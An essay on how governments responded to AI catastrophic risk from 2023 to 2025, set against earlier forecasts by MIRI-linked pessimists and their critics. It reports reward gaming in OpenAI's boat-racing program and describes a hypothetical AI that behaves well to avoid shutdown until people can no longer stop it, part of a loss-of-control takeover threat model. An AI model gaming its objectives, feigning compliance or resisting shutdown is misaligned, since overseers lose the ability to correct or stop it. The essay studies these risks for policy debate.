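# The rise and retreat of government attention to AI catastrophic risk, 2023 to 2025, and the forecast that governments would not respond

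## Catastrophic risk, takeoff speed and the kinds of government response

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI causes mass death, an irreversible loss of human control, or human extinction. Before 2023 it was mostly a subject for researchers, philosophers and a few technology executives. That year the British government held an international summit on the dangers of advanced AI, the US president ordered companies to report on their largest models, and both countries set up offices to test such models. Governments soon retreated from much of this. California's governor vetoed a safety bill in 2024, a new US president revoked the reporting order in January 2025, and later that year both countries dropped the word "safety" from the names of their testing offices.

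Some AI researchers and writers who expected disaster had long forecast that governments would not respond seriously. Whether events support that forecast depends on which danger they meant and what counts as a serious response.

### Two routes to catastrophe

In cases of misuse, a person wants the harm, or is careless about it, and AI supplies the missing ability. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientists and the will to kill on a large scale, but it lacked biological know-how. In 1995 it killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. Two years earlier, its members had sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo, and nobody died because they had grown a strain that vets use as a vaccine. The worry is that a good enough AI adviser would have pointed out the mistake. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think biological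 weapons are much easier to use than to defend against, and they expect the danger to grow if companies release highly capable models for anyone to download.

Loss of control does not require anyone to intend harm. Barnett and Scher define it as AI disempowering humanity in pursuit of goals that do not match our collective interests, and they think extinction would be the likely result. A small-scale example of the mechanism dates from 2016, when the AI company OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game. The designers wanted it to win races but rewarded it for points, which a boat collects by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, crashing and catching fire, without ever finishing the race. It scored about 20 percent higher than human players.

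Nobody was hurt, and anyone could have switched the program off. Predicting a catastrophe from this example requires two assumptions. The first is that far more capable systems will also end up with goals slightly different from the ones their developers intended. The second is that such a system can work out that being switched off would defeat those goals. It might then behave well until people could no longer stop it. The boat example is some evidence for the first assumption but none for the second. Barnett and Scher nevertheless call loss of control the default outcome if companies soon build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in every strategically relevant activity.

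The two routes ask different things of a government. Misuse resembles terrorism, and the obvious remedies are to keep dangerous capabilities away from dangerous people and to watch for attempts. With loss of control the hazard may arise in the developer's own computers before any product exists, so a law that governs only the sale and use of AI could arrive too late. (Barnett and Scher also count war between great powers and a permanent authoritarian regime among the catastrophes AI might bring. In those cases governments would be part of the danger.)

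### Fast and slow takeoff

"Takeoff" is the transition from AI about as capable as a person to AI far more capable than any person. A fast takeoff takes days to months, with little effect on the world beforehand. A slow takeoff takes years and has visible effects along the way. Usage varies. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom reserved "slow" for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries.

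People who expect a fast takeoff usually argue that once AI can do AI research as well as its developers, a company can run thousands of copies at once, and each improvement they find makes the copies better at finding the next. Those who expect a slow takeoff argue that progress is limited by the supply of chips and electricity, and by experiments that take time however skilled the researcher. They add that companies sell each intermediate system before its successor is ready, so the economic effects appear early. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend), stated the slow view as a testable prediction in 2018, that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even this slow takeoff would be startling to live through, because doubling in four years takes growth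 of about 19 percent a year. At the more familiar 3 percent, doubling takes about 23 years.

Takeoff speed matters to governments first because it determines how long they have to respond. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act, the best-known AI law, in April 2021, the European Parliament approved it in March 2024, and lawmakers set August 2026 as the date for it to apply in full (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*). A six-month takeoff could begin and end between two of these stages. A president can sign an order faster, but enforcing it requires inspectors and a list of who owns the relevant computers. In a fast takeoff, governments would therefore have roughly the tools they had built beforehand.

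A slow takeoff also leaves time for a warning shot, an alarming AI event short of catastrophe that might move governments to act. They might still not act, because a slow takeoff would also bring visible profits and military advantages, which are reasons to continue developing AI. Takeoff speed also matters for judging the forecast that governments will not respond. The forecast is almost true by definition if takeoff is fast and nobody sees it coming, but if takeoff is slow, it is a substantive claim about how governments behave when they have had years to observe AI's effects.

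### The pessimists and what they needed from governments

From here on, "the pessimists" refers to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and others who expected disaster from advanced AI and little useful help from governments. Many of them were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, founded in 2000.

MIRI began with technical research on how to build smarter-than-human AI whose goals are compatible with human survival. This research must succeed before somebody builds the dangerous system, and researchers at a small nonprofit don't control when that happens. Governments might be able to delay it. If MIRI could count on them to slow development, its researchers had more time, and persuading officials was worth a good deal of effort. Otherwise, nearly everything depended on finishing the research first.

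From mid-2023 MIRI turned towards policy and public communication, and its dependence on governments became explicit. Barnett and Scher, who work on its technical governance team, want a worldwide halt to frontier AI until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without risking catastrophe. They think this could take decades of research. If one company or country stops alone, its rivals can continue. They therefore ask states to build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to monitor advanced chips and stop dangerous projects on demand. Their plan depends on states having the political will to use it, and they offer no substitute if that will is absent.

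They favour only some kinds of government involvement, though. One of the scenarios they compare is a US national project, in which Washington races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide. They rate the danger of misuse there as low and the dangers of war and loss of control as high. For the light-touch regulation that they take to resemble the present, they rate both misuse and loss of control as high. These ratings are the two authors' judgement, not calculations, and somebody less worried about misaligned AI would rate the scenarios differently. But the general point doesn't depend on the ratings. A government can take AI extremely seriously and still, in the pessimists' view, make matters worse. Government spending and speeches on AI are therefore poor evidence of a response to catastrophic risk unless one knows their purpose.

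### Five kinds of response

It helps to sort responses by how much they demand. Older technologies supply an example of each kind.

1. Statements. A government names the danger and binds nobody. In November 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared together that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Neither gave up a warhead by saying so.
2. Public bodies with staff and budgets. The US National Transportation Safety Board, at work since 1967, investigates air crashes and recommends changes. It cannot force an airline or a manufacturer to adopt them.
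3. Duties to disclose or test. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency and let its inspectors check.
4. Enforceable limits on development. US law forbids laboratories to make certain dangerous pathogens resistant to drugs unless the government has approved the experiment.
5. An agreed halt. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. France and China did not sign and went on testing above ground for years, and the signatories continued underground.

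The scale measures how much a response demands, which can differ from how much it achieves. A well-staffed body with no legal powers may produce more information than an unenforced disclosure rule, and the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty reduced radioactive fallout without ending the arms race.

With AI, the obvious public body is an AI safety institute, a government office that tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) and studies their risks. Duties and limits raise a further difficulty, since a legislator has to write down which models they cover before anyone knows what those models can do. The common solution is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, one elementary piece of arithmetic. A standard approximation puts the training computation of a language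 model at

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of adjustable parameters in the model and $D$ the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens comes to about $10^{25}$ FLOP, the line that the EU later chose.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, explains the appeal of computation thresholds. The most capable models need vast computation, so a threshold can single out a handful of risky ones and leave most companies alone. The paper cites an estimate that the computation behind such models grows about fourfold a year. At that rate it grows sixteenfold in two years, and a fixed threshold that caught only a handful of models will then catch many more. Better algorithms create the opposite problem, because they let a developer reach the same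 ability while staying below the threshold.

US states can also pass their own AI laws, but federal action can block or override them. This is called pre-emption, and it means the duties or limits in a state law can stop applying without the state repealing them.

### Where governments stood at the end of 2022

The White House published its main document on AI harms, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, in October 2022. In their announcement, *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer complained of automated systems that watch or rank people at work and in schools, housing and banking. The consultancy Management Solutions, in its summary *Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights*, lists the Blueprint's five principles as safe and effective systems, protection against algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human to step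 in when the system fails. The first comes closest to catastrophic risk, but all five applied only to systems that could meaningfully affect the public's rights. The trade publication Global Data Review described the framework as non-binding (*White House releases blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, 2022).

The US government did take one much more forceful step that month, barring China from acquiring the most advanced computing chips. Ritchie and colleagues describe this as part of an effort to keep the American lead. The ban was an enforceable limit on AI development, but it targeted a rival's progress and restrained no American developer. It therefore fits the kind of government involvement that the pessimists feared as much as the kind they wanted.

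The EU was furthest along towards binding law. The European Commission's 2021 proposal would have banned a few uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and set mandatory requirements for "high-risk" ones. The requirements covered data quality, documentation, human oversight and robustness, with an assessment before sale. They were meant to prevent harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. The proposal's stated objectives did not mention catastrophe, and two features of its design made catastrophic risk hard to cover. The Commission classified a system by its intended purpose, as product-safety law does, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. It also based its list of stand-alone high-risk systems on risks that have "already materialised or are likely to materialise in the near future", which left out nearly everything the pessimists worried about.

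General-purpose AI entered the negotiations before ChatGPT was released. In September 2022 the software industry group BSA objected to a draft from the Czech presidency that would have applied most of the Act's requirements to such systems, whatever their use. On 6 December, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, announced a milder version in *Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act* (2022). Some high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems that might be used in high-risk products, and a later act would specify how. The same text exempted military uses and systems used solely for research and development. The law would therefore not have covered an accident inside a laboratory, where loss of control might begin.

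Of the three governments, only Britain's wrote directly about catastrophe. It had not always been inclined to. In 2018 a House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines and concluded that the real risks of AI were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". In 2019 Boris Johnson, as prime minister, warned the United Nations of "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future", but Ritchie and colleagues find no policy that immediately followed.

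The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) is more sober, and it contains more than the passing reference to the risk that people sometimes remember. Ministers wrote that they took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI with broad human-level abilities and goals its makers did not intend. They acknowledged that the idea may seem like science fiction but said the concern was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". Two of the strategy's ten governance actions follow from this. The first is for the Office for AI to coordinate an assessment of long-term safety across government. The second, last on the list, is to work with defence, national security and leading researchers on how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". As listed, neither action comes with funding or places a duty on any company, and the work on catastrophic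 risks is in the latest part of the timetable, "next 12 months and beyond". On the scale above, the strategy counts as a statement with a promise of staff work.

Ten months later, in July 2022, the government asked its regulators to focus on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks associated with AI". A regulator reading this would probably have considered non-aligned general AI a hypothetical risk. The request did not strictly contradict the strategy, because regulators deal with products in use and the strategy had assigned catastrophic risks to other parts of government.

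## What pessimists and their critics predicted before 2023

By the end of 2022, pessimists had been predicting how governments would respond to AI risk for about a decade, mostly in blog posts and chat logs, and well-informed people had been disagreeing with them in the comments. Hardly any of the pessimists wrote that governments would do nothing. Some expected governments to take the wrong kind of action, and one expected a rushed response that would come too late.

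### Event W

In *After critical event W happens, they still won't believe you*, Yudkowsky (2013) criticised a pattern of reasoning common among futurists. They expect some event to convince everybody of a proposition, which then changes people's attitudes and leads them to agree on the policy the futurist wanted all along. His first example was Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner against ageing whose supporters offered a prize for long-lived mice. Rejuvenating a two-year-old mouse so that it lived three more years was supposed to convince people that human rejuvenation is possible, turn them against the acceptance of death, and bring agreement on a research programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Yudkowsky expected a week of press excitement, some concerned bioethicists, and then silence.

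His second example was AI. He disagreed with hopeful people who thought that, as AI grew more sophisticated, everyone would realise "real AI" was coming and start to take Friendly AI (his term at the time for AI whose goals are safe for humanity) seriously. He predicted that the public would see no difference between the newest breakthrough and Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov at chess, or Watson winning a television quiz. People who already talked about robot overlords would go on doing so. Worries about unemployment would surface, and people who already advocated a basic income would use them to argue for it. The number of people concerned about Friendly AI would stay small.

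He doubted every step. After W, he expected a few more young scientists to accept X, but many of them not to go on to Y. He thought people in power were old and set in their ways, while Z was new and had no constituency. They would therefore use W as "argument fodder" for conventional policies that already had political backing, and would never consider Z.

This forecast leaves room for much government activity. A state that reacted to a startling AI system with research subsidies, trade restrictions and rules against biased algorithms would fit it, because all of those already had supporters. Officials seriously considering Z would count against it, but the post doesn't define Z for AI. A comment in the thread, apparently by Yudkowsky, describes it only as the sort of policies "we might consider wise" if a very fast takeoff were coming. Anyone who scores the forecast has to decide whether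 Z means technical research, which was MIRI's early aim, or a worldwide halt, which was its later one, and governments find it much easier to fund research than to stop an industry.

W is vague as well. When a reader asked for an example in AI, a commenter replied that the hopeful forecasters should supply one, since the prediction was theirs. The same commenter allowed that a program passing a restricted Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a human and tries to tell them apart, might cause "a big public brouhaha", but was unsure whether a program would pass any significant version before the end of the world. Chatbots now do well in short conversations of this kind.

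Yudkowsky cited the politics of inflation as evidence. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve created huge amounts of money and some people predicted hyperinflation, but inflation stayed low. Readers of economics blogs changed their minds. Members of Congress kept questioning the Fed's chairman about inflation, although mainstream economists, market prices and the actual figures all indicated that it was not a threat. If politicians couldn't update on so clear a case, he saw little hope that they would do better on AI. Commenters quickly found analogies that support other conclusions. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, the United States founded NASA within a year. Sputnik is a fair counterexample to the idea that governments ignore major technological developments. It is less reassuring about whether they respond well, since Washington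 responded by racing the Soviets.

In 2017 Yudkowsky added a psychological reason to expect inaction. His essay on why AI has no fire alarm begins with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for students sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. Yudkowsky explained that people look to others to see whether alarm is appropriate, while the others are doing the same and trying to appear calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under the door, but it makes it socially safe to leave. He argued that human-level AI would have no such alarm, only signs that people could always dispute. People who waited for a clearer signal would "not act at all until after it's essentially over, in the average case", according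 to a passage reprinted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter*. In the best case they would act too late to help much.

Yudkowsky addressed that sentence to people who wanted to postpone research on AI alignment until the technology was closer, though people sometimes read it as a forecast about governments. The same psychology would presumably apply to a cabinet, but he did not extend the essay's forecast to governments.

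### Whether elites would cope

In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, asked whether the world's elites (leaders of companies as well as governments) could handle the creation of human-level AI without the special efforts that Yudkowsky and Bostrom thought necessary. He set out an argument for hope but did not endorse it. Its basic structure came from the researcher Carl Shulman, though Muehlhauser warned that Shulman might not endorse the details.

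1. If visible signals precede AI, elites will probably take safety measures. They have dealt with asteroid risk and they spend heavily on climate change. Self-interest also favours safety more clearly than it does with climate, and information gets easier to find over time.
2. Visible signals probably will precede AI. New ideas often need years of tweaking before they work, and performance in vision, speech, games and robotics has mostly improved smoothly. Reports of human-level performance at one task after another should come faster as AI approaches. Researchers could also chart how well systems improve themselves.
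3. If elites take safety measures, they will manage the transition well. Leaders can find the best experts with crude guides such as Nobel prizes. Early AI systems can help to make later ones safe, and states can overcome arms races.

The first two steps support the intermediate conclusion that elites will probably act, and the third is that their action will probably succeed. Each step's uncertainty lowers the probability that the whole argument holds. A reader who gives each step an 80 percent chance, conditional on the earlier ones, would give all three together about 51 percent.

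Muehlhauser had three objections, one for each of the three steps. With the 2008 crisis, climate change and the Iraq War in mind, he argued that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning. He put the chance that AI arrives without visible signals above 10 percent. And he thought the safety measures elites did take would likely be insufficient. These objections still concede a lot, since visible signals might well be the normal case on his estimate, and the last objection assumes that governments or companies have already done something.

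In a follow-up, *Elites and AI*, Muehlhauser (2013) himself answered "probably not" and collected other people's opinions, warning that they were not a representative sample. The opinion most relevant to later events came from the cryptographer Wei Dai, who imagined a fairly optimistic world in which AI capability and AI safety both seem to progress steadily. He thought some system would still eventually become intelligent enough to escape control, and that mainstream elites might attempt "a last-minute scramble" to slow AI down and find better methods of control, but likely too late to make a difference.

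A burst of government activity does not refute Wei Dai's forecast, because he expected that one might happen. The forecast fails only if the burst comes early enough to work. Nobody can tell that at the time, so the forecast is hard to score, even though it is reasonable.

The economist James Miller worried that governments would race to build superhuman AI even if they understood the danger. Suppose the American and Chinese militaries can each develop it slowly, which is safer, or quickly. Both would prefer that both go slowly. But if the Americans know that China will go slowly, they may accept some extra risk of disaster for a better chance of coming first, and if they know that China will hurry, they have an even clearer reason to hurry themselves. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Anna Salamon, a MIRI researcher, was more hopeful because an AI that kills everybody leaves no winner to enjoy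 the profits. Their disagreement depends on how much risk haste adds. Racing is pointless if the added risk is close to certain death, but if the generals think it is 5 percent, they face Miller's dilemma. Robin Hanson, another economist, called Miller's assumptions extreme and unlikely, though he gave no reasons in the reply that Muehlhauser quotes.

### What the optimists expected to see

Muehlhauser's collection also includes the most specific forecast on the other side, which came from Christiano. He expected it to become fairly clear "some time in advance, perhaps years" that AI broadly competitive with humans was coming. As this became clear, he expected able researchers to move into relevant work and governments to grow more concerned with social impacts and safety. He also expected serious observers to foresee an economy in which human workers hardly matter, and a lot of thinking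 about how to handle it, "both in public and within governments".

On the scale of responses in the previous section, this amounts to statements and staff work. Christiano did not predict that governments would impose limits on developers, and his optimism didn't depend on such limits. He thought developers would learn to control AI because each hard control problem would follow a slightly easier one with slightly lower stakes. He also thought a company with a system it can't control has a strong commercial reason to fix it, though he listed ways this could all go wrong. His forecast about governments is therefore easy to satisfy. It is also compatible with most of what the pessimists wrote, since officials can be concerned for years without ever considering Z.

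In the comments under Yudkowsky's 2013 post, one commenter claimed that people had foreseen every big economic effect of technology at least a few years ahead. He gave AI a 10 percent chance of being a surprise and thought good-faith attempts to soften its impact were very likely. Someone replied that predicting an economic boom is easier than anticipating a very fast takeoff and adopting the right policies for it. The first commenter answered that the right policies are those that keep people in control of the world, and that nearly everybody already wants that.

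If he is right, Yudkowsky's chain has fewer steps than it seems to, because a minister can support keeping humans in control without first adopting an exotic philosophy (Y). But agreeing on that aim is easier than agreeing on how to achieve it. A government that wants humans to remain in charge may still believe it must build the most powerful AI before a rival does.

The philosopher Stefan Schubert gave a more general reason to discount gloomy forecasts in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016). He argued that people who predict disasters tend to underestimate how hard others will work to avoid them. Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to do nothing effective to avert revolution. He also cited predictions of environmental ruin and the Y2K problem, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits.

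He saw two causes: extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it, and forecasters switch between predicting a disaster and warning of one. A warning that disaster will follow "if no action is taken" has little force, since everyone knows somebody will do something. A flat prediction is more frightening, and it may prompt enough action to prevent the disaster.

Readers replied with examples of people who did sleepwalk into disaster, including the diplomats of July 1914 and the bankers of 2007. Schubert answered that he had never denied such cases. He claimed that people predict sleepwalking more often than it happens, which is one consideration among several. Even that claim is hard to test, because testing it requires a fair sample of old warnings, and when a threat fades it is often unclear whether anyone's efforts were the reason.

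He then added five conditions under which sleepwalking is more likely:

- the catastrophe arrives too fast for anyone to react;
- it is unclear or hard to observe beforehand;
- voters have more pressing concerns;
- conflict or free-riding gets in the way;
- the problem proves technically harder than people first thought.

Schubert named artificial general intelligence as a possible case of the second exception. The pessimists would have said that all five applied to AI. His essay therefore helps the optimists less than its title suggests, because it gives a reason to distrust pessimism in general but lists exceptions that may well apply to AI.

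### "They don't"

Yudkowsky's most explicit statements about governments come from a series of online conversations he held in September 2021, which MIRI later published with little editing. In the first, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), an anonymous participant asked whether he was gloomy for technical or social reasons. He said his reasons were technical. He argued that if a handful of major governments were unwilling to start a nuclear war over AI, they could not stop somebody else from building the fatal system within three months or two years. He had written fiction about a world that shut down progress in its computing industry, but he said that "Earth was never going to go down that route".

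Another participant suggested spreading public fear of AI research. Yudkowsky replied that people cannot steer such fear. Opportunistic officials might turn it into "We must have Our AGI first", and a government project would be more hopeless and harder to improve than the AI company DeepMind. He offered this as an example of what happens in real life and gave no probability. In a preface to the published version, he passed on a caution from the researcher Andrew Critch that if people believe coordination is impossible, they won't attempt it, which makes the forecast come true. This is the reverse of Schubert's mechanism, and the pessimists' forecasts may have slightly influenced the outcome they predicted.

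On 14 September Richard Ngo, a researcher then at OpenAI, pressed him on how governments would react. His best guess was "They don't." He expected governments to prepare for advanced AI, before it killed anybody, about as much as they had prepared for the mortgage crisis before any mortgages defaulted. He was not sure this was more than 50 percent likely, but he thought it far likelier than any equally simple alternative. He did put more than 50 percent on a forecast about any single named government, such as the US or the UK: it would not react to AI in a more coordinated and effective way than it had to pandemics before 2020 or to mortgage defaults before 2007. He thought two governments somewhere might get as far as a talk between cabinet officials.

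In MIRI's one-line summary of this exchange, Yudkowsky predicts that governments won't prepare, coordinate or otherwise competently engage. The summary omits his hedges, so quoting it makes him look more certain than he was.

Governments had also prepared for pandemics more than his comparison suggests. Before 2020 the US kept a national stockpile of medical supplies, Britain had rehearsed an influenza pandemic in a 2016 exercise, and most rich countries had written plans. A government could set up an AI office, hold exercises and publish a strategy without doing more about AI than governments had done about pandemics. They did much less about mortgage defaults before 2007, so whether his forecast was right may depend on which of his two comparisons one uses.

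He thought the most cooperation one could reasonably hope for was what Washington and Moscow managed during the Cold War, when they installed a direct line between their leaders and avoided steps that might lead to full nuclear war. He doubted that today's governments could install such a line if it did not already exist. In a comment of 25 September, he said that an effort comparable to the Second World War would start to buy significant time, but that states would not reach or even approach it. Shulman later shifted his view slightly by pointing out that all advanced chips depend on a single supply chain, with one maker of the crucial lithography machines, so controlling AI chips might need only the level of cooperation seen in the First World War.

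These numbers reflected the disagreement about takeoff. Soares, who moderated, suspected that Ngo pictured governments reacting after a decade of enormous economic change and a couple of warning shots. Yudkowsky expected the relevant politics to happen more or less "the day after tomorrow", with eerily human chatbots as the nearest thing to a warning. His forecast, "They don't", therefore applies mainly to a fast takeoff.

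### The pandemic as a practice run

Both men had already drawn on COVID-19. Yudkowsky's favourite example was the US Food and Drug Administration stopping hospitals from using their own virus tests while the official tests were giving bad results. The best rule he could find that would have allowed for this was that government reacts "with a flabbergasting level of incompetence", in some specific way that nobody can foresee. Ngo objected that Yudkowsky always chose the gloomy reading. He thought one might equally conclude that governments will restrict new technologies at colossal expense over a small risk of great harm, though he didn't present this as his main forecast. He asked who had foreseen the lockdowns. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't, and that he had not even realised they were an option.

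The Covid lockdowns are evidence against the view that governments are inert. They are weaker evidence that governments would act to prevent a disaster, because governments imposed them when people were already dying. The pessimists believe that with AI there may be no stage when people are already dying and governments can still respond.

In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, Soares (2022) recalled advice he had given in early 2021 to effective altruists, members of a movement that uses calculation to decide how to do good and takes both pandemics and AI seriously. He had told them to do everything possible to make governments sane about biological risk, as practice for AI. His test was whether the world could agree to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists study a pathogen by giving it new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. A pandemic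 had just killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. Soares argued that if the world could not agree on a ban after a warning shot like that, it would not agree on anything as difficult as AI.

Soares argued from an easier case, biology research, to a harder one, AI. Public money often pays for the biology labs, and he reckoned that the interest group behind this research was half a dozen scientists who found it cool. Yet by October 2022, he wrote, the effort to restrict it had achieved approximately nothing. AI is the harder case because it has enormous commercial forces behind it and the argument for expecting catastrophe is murkier.

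He considered two reasons for hope. One was that AI might need only small and imprecise help from government, a view he said he didn't really understand. The other was that the sensible advisers were too junior in 2021 and may have more influence in twenty years. He had some sympathy for this but doubted that good advisers make much difference. He concluded that people who count on a warning shot should explain why sensible people would have so much more influence in 2041.

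The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave the best reply. He argued that a government can be competent at one thing and hopeless at another that is objectively easier, because it is "big and diverse and crazy", and that COVID was weak evidence because it was a single case. He suggested there was still some hope, perhaps 10 percent, and asked for examples of governments doing well on problems harder than COVID. Readers in that discussion and elsewhere offered Y2K, the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, the tracking of dangerous asteroids, and the American programme that secured Soviet nuclear weapons after 1991. Others mentioned the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals and the slow spread of nuclear weapons.

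These cases weaken the inference that governments that fail at an easier task will also fail at a harder one. If slowing nuclear proliferation was harder than banning gain-of-function research would be, as one reader argued, then failure to ban the research proves little about whether governments can manage harder tasks. The cases are weaker evidence about AI itself. Kaj Sotala, another commenter, recalled the philosopher Anders Sandberg summing up his research on such bans as "things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them". Chemical weapons had lost much of their military value, and industry found substitutes for the ozone-destroying gases, whereas a great many people want AI. A defender of Soares added that AI would require a government to perform better than any has before, so ordinary successes don't show that governments could handle it.

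Some readers disputed the facts of the test. One asked what this valiant effort had consisted of. Another said that President Biden's Build Back Better plan had included $30 billion for pandemic preparedness, which was dropped during negotiations. A commenter in Britain had found it easy to influence policy during the pandemic and wished more people had tried.

Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger, both alignment researchers, questioned whether governments were the right audience at all. For them a warning shot would mainly persuade AI companies and scientists. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, put numbers on the broader hope that warning shots by any route would turn a doomed world into a flourishing one. He gave 75 percent to at least one occurring, 50 percent to people worried about AI having a good plan ready, 35 percent to their having the influence to carry it out, and 5 percent to the plan being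 enough:

$$0.75 \times 0.50 \times 0.35 \times 0.05 \approx 0.0066$$

The product is about two-thirds of one percent. The last factor lowers it the most, and reflects how hard Lifland thinks the AI problem is. Even if the plan and the influence were certain, the total would be only 3.75 percent. Thomas Larsen, another commenter, agreed that warning shots probably won't save us but disagreed with Lifland about nearly every reason. He thought a warning shot was less than 10 percent likely but was far more hopeful about what would follow one.

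US policy on Soares's test case, gain-of-function research, has changed since then. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an order that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight. He also directed officials to suspend such federally funded research in the US until the White House had written a new policy. That summer the National Institutes of Health suspended dozens of pathogen studies. The White House had 120 days to write the new policy and missed that deadline in early September 2025.

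The claim that governments would do approximately nothing about this research no longer holds for the United States. The order's limits have real consequences for laboratories that depend on federal grants, but the order came more than five years after the pandemic began and falls far short of the worldwide ban that Soares asked for. He also wanted substantial funding for things that would help, such as vaccine infrastructure, but in August 2025 the US health department wound down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

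The restriction also doesn't seem to owe much to the patient advisers in Soares's second hopeful scenario. By 2025 many Republicans believed that a laboratory had caused the pandemic, and limits on this research had become popular among them. This looks most like the government Kokotajlo described, which does a sensible thing late and for its own reasons while doing the opposite in a related area. Washington had also paused funding for some gain-of-function work in 2014 and lifted the pause in 2017, so even a government that acts may not keep its policy in place.

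### Four claims

"Governments would not respond" can mean at least four things, and the evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

**Governments would not notice.** Yudkowsky came closest to predicting this in 2013, but he was writing about society at large. His complaint about people in power was that they would not support Z. His 2021 remark "They don't" was about preparation and coordination, and a government can notice a danger without preparing for it. Muehlhauser saw a more than 10 percent chance that there would be no visible signals to notice. Christiano instead predicted that governments would become concerned, perhaps years in advance.

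**Governments would not consider the policy that was needed.** Yudkowsky made this claim in 2013, and only he made it in general form. His 2021 remark about the computing industry is similar, but it is about what the world would do rather than what it would discuss. Soares complained that governments had failed to adopt a ban, which is different from never considering one.

Most of the pessimists held some version of the view that **what governments did would be insufficient**. Muehlhauser thought this likely, Wei Dai thought it true of any last-minute scramble, and Yudkowsky thought states would not approach the effort required. Soares argued for it by analogy. This claim is the hardest to settle before the outcome is known, because people who disagree about how dangerous AI is will disagree about how much is enough. Yudkowsky's comparison with pandemics before 2020 is the closest any of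 them came to a fixed measure.

None of them predicted that governments' alarm about AI would fade. Yudkowsky did write that discussion would die off after a week, but he was writing about the mouse.

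## The surge of 2023: from open letters to Bletchley and the US executive order

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. Two weeks later people publicly asked governments to stop AI companies from building anything stronger. No government did so, but by early November the US president had ordered developers to report on their largest models, and 28 countries had signed a declaration that mentions catastrophic harm from AI.

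### Two calls for a halt

The first call came on 29 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, released the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories wanted all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably. If the labs didn't do this quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". During the pause, labs and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols, and independent auditors were to check that labs followed them. More than 31,000 people eventually signed. In its newsletter, the institute listed the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among the backers.

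The signatories could have signed for different reasons, since the letter's concerns range from propaganda and lost jobs to the loss of control of civilisation. The pause it requested was also hard to apply, because a lab doesn't know how powerful a model is until it has trained it. A footnote cites gain-of-function research as an example of a technology that society had already paused, though a few months earlier Soares had used it as his example of governments failing to act.

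No leading lab paused. Elon Musk, who signed, had incorporated a new AI company, xAI, earlier that month.

Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), published in TIME the same day, called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large clusters of AI chips, track every AI chip sold, and cap the computation anyone may use to train a system, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

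In his 2013 post, Yudkowsky predicted that people in power would never consider Z, the policy he thought necessary, but he did not say what Z would be for AI. The Z he describes in the TIME article is an agreed halt on the scale of responses, with more enforcement than the 1963 test ban had.

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum argued mostly about the airstrikes. Some pointed out that he was proposing to attack countries that had not signed any agreement. Others replied that states already think about nuclear proliferation this way, and that Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a war. One reader answered that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons, so the precedents don't help much with China.

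Another reader thought the plan sensible if disaster is 99 percent likely without it, and insane if the chance is below 20 percent. But a 20 percent chance of human extinction would still justify a great deal. The objection holds only if bombing Chinese data centres would probably start a nuclear war, which the reader also believed. Yudkowsky's defenders expected threats and sanctions to be enough nearly every time once the major powers had agreed.

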